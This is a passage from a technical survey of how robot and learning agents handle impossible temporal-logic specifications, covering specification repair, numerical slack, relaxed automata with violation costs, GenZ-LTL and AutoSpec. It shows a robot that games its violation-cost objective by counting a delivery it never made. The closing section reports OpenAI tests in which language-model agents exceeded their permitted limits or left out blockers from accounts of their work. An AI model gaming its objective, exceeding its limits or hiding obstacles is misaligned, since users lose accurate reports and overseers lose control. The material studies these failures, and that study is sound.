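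Zhang and colleagues generated 20 problems of this kind with an arm simulator, and ATLAS solved all of them, taking 37 seconds on average. Flie, an earlier tool that had to list formulas until it found a suitable one, solved one problem within the three-minute limit. The researchers produced the rejected traces by negating part of the intended formula, so these examples were probably more informative than a person's would be.

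ATLAS can also weaken a safety rule without discarding it. For example, a radiation-therapy machine must have a protective spreader in place whenever it is in X-ray mode. This rule can make switching modes impossible, because the spreader may move out before the switch is complete. From examples of acceptable and unsafe behaviour, ATLAS learned a rule that requires the spreader only when the machine is in X-ray mode and the beam is firing. To ensure that the new rule is weaker, the user restricts ATLAS to adding conditions to the "if" part and alternatives to the "then" part. ATLAS solved 53 of 78 such problems, compared with 30 for Flie.

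The delivery robot's rule about staff rooms could change in the same way. If the manager accepts a trip through empty rooms and rejects one during a meeting, the software could weaken G ¬staff to G(meeting → ¬staff). The robot could then wait in the hall until a meeting ended. The new rule works only if someone supplies the *meeting* label correctly.

### Numerical slack

Rules about measured quantities can be relaxed by degrees. In signal temporal logic (STL), each formula has a score that is positive when a trajectory satisfies it with a margin and negative when the trajectory violates it. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, use these scores for a controller that repeatedly replans a short distance ahead. If its rules conflict, such a controller finds no plan and may stop. Wu and Lyu mention reports of robotaxis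 that blocked an ambulance.

Their method divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. Each negotiable rule gets some slack, which is the amount by which its score may fall below zero. The first stage finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible. A total of zero means there was no conflict.

Suppose a car must stay a metre away from a parked van and must not cross the centre line, but the lane is 0.4 metres too narrow for both. The car could cross the line by 0.4 metres, pass 0.4 metres too close to the van, or violate each rule by 0.2 metres. The total slack is the same in every case, so the first stage does not distinguish between them.

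The second stage compares the consequences of such plans. For each nearby road user, Wu and Lyu multiply the probability of a collision by its severity and by that person's vulnerability, which is higher for a pedestrian than for someone in a car. They then look for plans that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. To find them, the software minimises one objective while keeping the others below fixed limits, and repeats this with different limits. The designer can also allow slightly more rule-breaking than the minimum, in case that makes the plan much safer.

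The first stage is sensitive to units. The slack for a speed limit is 3.6 times as large in kilometres per hour as in metres per second, which could change which rule is relaxed. The score of an "always" rule also reflects only the worst moment, not how long a violation lasts. The second stage shows the remaining trade-offs, but it returns several plans, and someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

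### Changing the robot or its surroundings

Kim and colleagues revise the goal because they assume that the robot and its environment cannot change. That assumption is often too strict. They cite work by Moritz Göbelbecker and others on "excuses" for failing to find a plan, which are changes to the starting situation that would have made the task solvable. On the delivery robot's floor, one such change would be mopping the wet corridor.

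Another option is to give the robot a new skill. Software can model the skill as an extra move on the map, trying one move at a time and repeating the feasibility test. Only two moves would each, if added alone, let the delivery robot obey all three rules: hall to office and dock to office. An engineer would then have to find out whether either is physically possible, for example through a hatch between the hall and the office. This method is much like searching for deletions, but it leaves the user's rules intact.

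The robot can also ask the user about its surroundings. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, it phrases the assumption it needs as a question about the objects around it. The researchers demonstrated this on two tabletop pick-and-place tasks. The demonstrations show that the robot can ask a relevant question, but not how often people answer it correctly.

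When the assumption is about what people will do, the robot can present it to them as advice. The delivery robot might ask the staff to leave the door unlocked until it has passed. Their agreement is better evidence for the assumption than the manager's guess, but they may forget, so the robot still needs a safe response to a locked door.

### Who should approve a change?

Who should approve a change to the specification depends on what is being changed. The recipient of a parcel can say whether a handover in the hall is good enough, but the people who work in the staff rooms have a better claim to decide whether the robot may enter them. An assumption about the door needs approval from someone who controls the door or knows how the staff use it, and a new skill needs approval from an engineer.

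People can approve changes to the specification before the robot starts. A list of substitutions permits only the changes on it, and Wu and Lyu's non-negotiable rules can never be relaxed. Kim and colleagues' basic method offers less protection because it treats deleting a prohibition the same as deleting a goal. AuRUS often produces hundreds of candidate repairs, so a person has to choose among them afterwards. Brizzio and colleagues say that a domain expert would need to review them.

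There is little evidence that people choose the revision they need. Kim, Kamale, Brizzio, Zhang and their colleagues measured running times, costs and the number of problems solved, but not how well users chose. The closest evidence, from studies of people checking specifications, is discouraging. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to approve specifications that allowed their team to lose.

Showing people behaviour instead of formulas may work better. Prasad and colleagues' tool PICK does this by asking users to judge traces that some candidate formulas accept and others reject. Revisions could be judged the same way. A revision that only deletes or weakens requirements never forbids anything new, so the manager would need to see only traces that the old specification rejected and the new one accepts. For the revision without *office* in the second row, one such trace is { }, { }, {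 }, …, in which the robot never leaves its dock. AuRUS can strengthen some parts of a specification while weakening others, so its users would also need to see traces that the repair newly forbids.

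## What can an agent do when it does not know whether its task is possible?

Someone has to know that a specification is impossible before they can revise it. The building manager can find this out by searching the map, but a robot without a map can learn only from its own attempts. If none of them has succeeded, it cannot tell whether the task is impossible or just hard.

More attempts help less than one might expect. Suppose the robot follows one policy for 1,000 independent episodes and fails every time. A policy that succeeds in 0.3% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result, and the robot may learn little from these failures about policies it has not tried. Yang and colleagues' theorem shows that no fixed amount of training is enough to learn F office in every environment, so this problem has no general remedy.

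### A reward that never arrives

If the robot is rewarded only in "done", Q-learning estimates that start at 0 remain at 0 on this floor. In the hall, the robot can stay, return to the dock, enter the wet cell or enter staff room A, so if it breaks ties at random, it chooses a forbidden cell half the time.

If a robot is rewarded only for fully satisfying its specification, it scores 0 whether it waits at its dock or drives back and forth through the water all day. It therefore has no reason to prefer a cautious failure to a harmful one.

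A penalty for forbidden steps would break the tie, but it can discourage the robot from a task that is possible. Suppose a dry but slippery path to the office ran beside the wet cell. A robot that slips into the wet cell several times before its first delivery receives only penalties, and may learn to stay at the dock. A shield would prevent the forbidden steps, but it would not reveal whether another route exists.

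### Letting the automaton read a different label

*Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) changes the product so that an agent with an impossible task still has a goal to pursue. In the ordinary product, the automaton always moves to "broken" when the robot enters the wet cell.

In the relaxed product, an action combines a physical move with a label for the automaton to read. The robot can enter the wet cell and have the automaton read an empty label, so the automaton stays in "not yet". The relaxed product has the same 18 pairs of cells and automaton states as before, but it adds every automaton transition that some label would allow. All 18 pairs can now occur, including the six that contain "done". The physical moves keep their real probabilities, so the robot still cannot move through a wall.

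*Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) defines the violation cost of a false label as the number of propositions in which the real label differs from the nearest label that would allow the same transition. {staff} differs from the empty label in one proposition, and {wet} differs from {office} in two. If the real label allows the transition, the violation cost is zero. The total violation cost of a trace is the sum over its steps.

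Cai and colleagues proved in 2020 that the relaxed product always offers some way to keep visiting accepting states, and that a feasible task still has a solution with no violation cost. The agent can therefore pursue the same objective whether or not its task is possible. (They call a task feasible if some policy satisfies it with any probability above zero, so a task with one chance in a million counts.)

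For the delivery robot, the costs are as follows.

| Behaviour | False labels | Violation cost | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet route, then stay in the office | wet cell read as empty | 1 | 3 |
| Staff route, then stay in the office | both staff rooms read as empty | 2 | 4 |
| Wait at the dock | dock read as the office, once | 1 | 0 |

The penalty for waiting is no higher than for the wet route. The automaton needs to read {office} only once to reach "done", and the dock's empty label differs from {office} in one proposition. The automaton then stays in "done" as long as the robot avoids the forbidden cells.

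### Satisfaction first, then violation, then effort

The methods based on the relaxed product rank three aims. The agent must first satisfy the automaton's acceptance condition, using false labels if necessary. Among the behaviours that do so, it should minimise the violation cost, and among those with equal violation cost, its effort.

The 2022 method enforces the order of the last two by adding the distance travelled to β times the violation cost, where β is a large number. If β is 100 and each move has length 1, the wet route scores 103, the staff route 204 and waiting 100. Waiting has the lowest score, so the robot stays at its dock and counts one delivery it has not made.

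This result depends on treating every proposition as equally important. If the penalty for a false *office* were 3 and the other penalties stayed the same, waiting would score 300 and the robot would take the wet route. If the penalty for a false *wet* were also 3, the wet route would score 303 and the robot would take the staff route.

The 2020 method averages the violation cost over all steps, which suits tasks that never end. For a single delivery, the average is 0 for all three behaviours in the table, because a finite number of violations does not change the average over an infinite trace. A robot could circle the staff rooms for a week before staying in the office and still have an average of 0.

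Now suppose the robot has to travel between the dock and the office forever. A round trip through the wet cell takes six moves, two of them into the water, so the average cost per move is 1/3. A round trip through the staff rooms takes eight moves, four of them into staff rooms, so the average is 1/2. This measure favours the wet route, as the sum did. But a robot that stays at its dock and counts an imaginary office visit once every 1,000 steps has an average of 0.001. An agent that minimises the average will therefore attempt an impossible goal as rarely as it can.

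Cai and colleagues combine violation and effort by multiplying the effort of each step by exp(β × violation cost). They state that a large β guarantees that violation always takes precedence over effort. This holds if every step takes the same effort and all violations are the same size, but not in general. Suppose two loops each have ten steps, and every step takes one unit of effort. The first loop has one label that is wrong in two propositions, for an average violation of 0.2. The second has three labels that are each wrong in one proposition, for an average of 0.3. With β equal to 5, the combined cost is about 2,200 per step for the first loop and 45 for the second, and a larger β widens this gap. The method therefore chooses the second loop, even though it has more violation.

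Another way to control the trade-off is to relax only part of the specification. *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2020) divides the specification into hard safety requirements and a soft task. The robot detects only nearby obstacles and replans as it moves. It must always meet the hard requirements. Its next priority is to satisfy the soft task as fully as it can, followed by collecting optional rewards.

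### Learning with violation costs

An agent can learn in the relaxed product without knowing how likely its moves are to succeed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2021) assume only that the agent can observe its current state and label. The agent receives a reward in accepting states and a penalty for each violation. They prove that, with suitable rewards, any algorithm that maximises the expected return finds a policy that meets the relaxed acceptance condition and, as a second priority, reduces the violation cost.

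That guarantee describes the best policy, which an agent may not have found after a given amount of training. An agent whose best known behaviour has a cost of 1 cannot be sure that no behaviour has a cost of 0. The agent also learns the cost of forbidden steps by taking them, so the method does not make exploration safe.

An alternative is to reward an agent for completing as many separate parts of a task as it can. Hasanbeig and colleagues did this in 2019 with automata that have several sets of accepting states. Cai and colleagues point out that this does not help when the automaton has only one such set and the agent cannot reach it. The task "visit region 1, then region 2, then region 3" produces an automaton with only one set, as does the delivery robot's specification, whose only accepting state is "done".

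The 2022 paper extends the relaxed product to robots that move continuously and whose response to controls is unknown. Adding violation costs directly to the rewards of a neural network did not work reliably, because the network has to balance two aims and nothing guarantees the balance. The paper therefore separates planning from learning:

- A planner grows a tree of possible paths through the workspace and picks the one with the least violation, ignoring how the robot actually moves.
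- The software cuts this path into short reach-avoid tasks.
- A separate network learns each task. It gets a small reward whenever the robot comes closer to the target along the path than ever before, a much larger one at the target, and a penalty for a collision.

Cai and colleagues tested this on a simulated car and quadrotor. The car had to keep visiting three regions and its starting point, but obstacles enclosed one of the regions. In both environments, the method learned better than the alternatives they tried, including one that gave the violation penalty directly to the learner. When they removed the obstacles, the method satisfied the original task exactly. In 50 further trials with 12 randomly placed regions, it always found a plan, while an earlier method that assumes a feasible task found none when a region was out of reach.

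In these tests the agent did not have to discover that its task was impossible, because the planner was given the locations of the obstacles and regions. Only the robot's dynamics were unknown. The planner also considered only collision-free paths, so the car could skip a region but could not hit an obstacle to reach one.

### One subgoal at a time

GenZ-LTL, the method that did best in *SpecRLBench*, handles impossible goals differently, by trying one goal for a limited time and then switching to another. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *One Subgoal at a Time*. Like DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL uses the formula's automaton to find subgoals, each with a label to reach and labels to avoid. But its policy takes in only the current subgoal, not the whole sequence, and the agent trains on randomly chosen subgoals one at a time.

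For each subgoal, the agent learns to estimate the discounted reward it can expect for reaching the target and the worst violation that will occur from its current state onwards. A worst violation of zero or less means that the agent stays safe throughout. The feasible set, as Guo and colleagues call it, contains the states from which some policy can stay safe. It is a learned counterpart of a shield's winning region. It concerns only safety, so it includes the delivery robot's dock even though the robot's specification is infeasible.

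The agent should maximise its reward without any violation when it is in the feasible set, the states from which violations can be avoided. In any other state, it should ignore the reward and make the worst violation as small as possible. The agent does not know the feasible set in advance, so training uses a penalty as an approximation. The penalty's weight depends on the state and grows where the policy is unsafe.

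This objective ranks failures, which a reward for full satisfaction does not. Under it, an agent about to slide into a forbidden zone should enter it as little as possible. But the objective depends only on the worst moment. If a robot is already in the wet cell and every wet step counts the same, leaving at once and staying for an hour have the same worst violation, so this part of the objective gives the robot no reason to leave.

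At test time, the agent picks the subgoal with the best balance of expected reward and safety. If it does not reach that subgoal within a time limit, it switches to another. The limit is based on the longest time that any subgoal took at the end of training. If that was 200 steps and the designer allows 50% extra, the agent switches after 300. The failed attempt does not spoil the task, provided the agent avoided the forbidden labels.

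Guo and colleagues tested the switch with the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), in a plane of coloured zones where blue and green never overlapped. They placed blue and green nearer to the agent than magenta, so the agent usually first looked for a place that was both blue and green. The older methods tended to get stuck on this impossible subgoal, while GenZ-LTL switched to magenta after a timeout.

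The other tests used only satisfiable formulas. On four long formulas in the coloured zones, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of trajectories and violated the formula in 1%. DeepLTL, the next best, succeeded in 87% and violated it in 3%. On three tasks that never end, GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 3% to 7% of trajectories, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL.

The delivery robot would have a single subgoal, to reach *office* while avoiding *wet* and *staff*. A well-trained GenZ-LTL agent would stay in the dock and the hall until its time ran out, find no other subgoal to try, and return a failure. This seems right for a robot whose prohibitions are hard. Under the relaxed product, the robot would instead take the wet route if the delivery were valuable enough.

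A failure does not prove that the task is impossible. The office might be 400 steps away when the limit is 300. The agent also chooses subgoals greedily, and an early choice can block a later one. Suppose a formula lets the robot collect a parcel from either of two rooms, and the door of the nearer room locks behind it. If the robot enters that room, it completes its first subgoal but can never deliver the parcel. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent that can return to its starting point could try every sequence of subgoals, but note that without a model it cannot tell in advance whether the formula is satisfiable in its environment.

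### When the specification is too coarse

An agent may also fail to learn a task that is possible but described too loosely. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal. Part of the region is a trap with no way out. Entering the trap counts as reaching the region, so the robot is rewarded for a step that makes the goal unreachable.

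Their software, AutoSpec, works with a language called SpectRL, in which the user joins reach-avoid tasks with "then" and "or". It represents the specification as a graph, where each point is a region and each edge is a reach-avoid task. When the agent has learned a policy for an edge but succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sample trajectories and tries four changes in order:

- It shrinks the target to the area around the states that the agent actually reached, and adds places where the agent failed to the forbidden area.
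- It adds a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful trajectories.
- It separates the starting states that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps only the good ones.
- It looks for a detour through other regions already in the graph.

AutoSpec keeps the first change that raises the success rate above a chosen threshold, then retrains the agent. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each type of change in a small environment designed to require that change.

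| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap inside the target region | shrink the target | 15% | 85% |
| Dangerous narrow passage | enlarge the forbidden area | 30% | 75% |
| Long route | add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting states hopeless | keep only the good ones | 40% | 80% |

The last result depends on whether the agent can choose where to enter a region. An agent with that choice can learn to enter at a good place, but if the environment puts it in a hopeless starting state, removing that state from the specification does not help.

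AutoSpec is sound, meaning that every trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. A refinement therefore cannot drop a requirement to make learning easier, or make an infeasible specification feasible. No trace on the delivery robot's floor satisfies the three rules, so no trace satisfies a stricter version, however many waypoints AutoSpec adds. The robot needs a weaker specification, which AutoSpec cannot produce.

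AutoSpec is also incomplete, because it can fail to find a refinement that would have worked. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. In environments with continuous states, even the question of whether a given policy reaches a region with at least a given probability is undecidable in general, so no program can answer it correctly in every case. This problem does not arise on a finite map such as the delivery robot's, since a search of the product always ends. In a continuous environment, though, failure to find a refinement is not evidence that the task is impossible.

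The largest test used a grid of 100 rooms and a task with several stages and alternative routes. With DiRL, a learning algorithm that works through the graph systematically, AutoSpec raised the success rate from almost zero to about 60%. In randomly generated versions, the success rate rose from about 20% to about 60%, and the average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. Each success rate is the product of the success rates of the edges along the best path. This calculation assumes that success on one edge does not depend on how the agent completed the previous one.

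AutoSpec failed with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its effort over all the edges at once. The agent never completed the later edges, so AutoSpec had no successful trajectories from which to compute a refinement and reported that it could not continue.

This failure limits what AutoSpec can show about a task that seems impossible. AutoSpec needs some successes on an edge, and a single success already shows that the edge is possible. An agent that has never succeeded might need a stricter specification to guide it, a weaker one that it can satisfy, or just more training. It cannot tell which from its own record, so it helps if the agent stays safe and tells someone who knows more about the environment.

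### Do agents report that they are blocked?

GenZ-LTL and AutoSpec report failure because their programmers wrote a rule for it. An agent driven by a language model usually has to describe its own difficulties, and it may omit them or try to work around them. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their permitted limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, exceeded those limits in 48% of cases, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

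A model can respect its limits and still give a misleading account of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". If an agent does not mention the missing file, its user may accept a faulty result and has no reason to check whether the task was possible.
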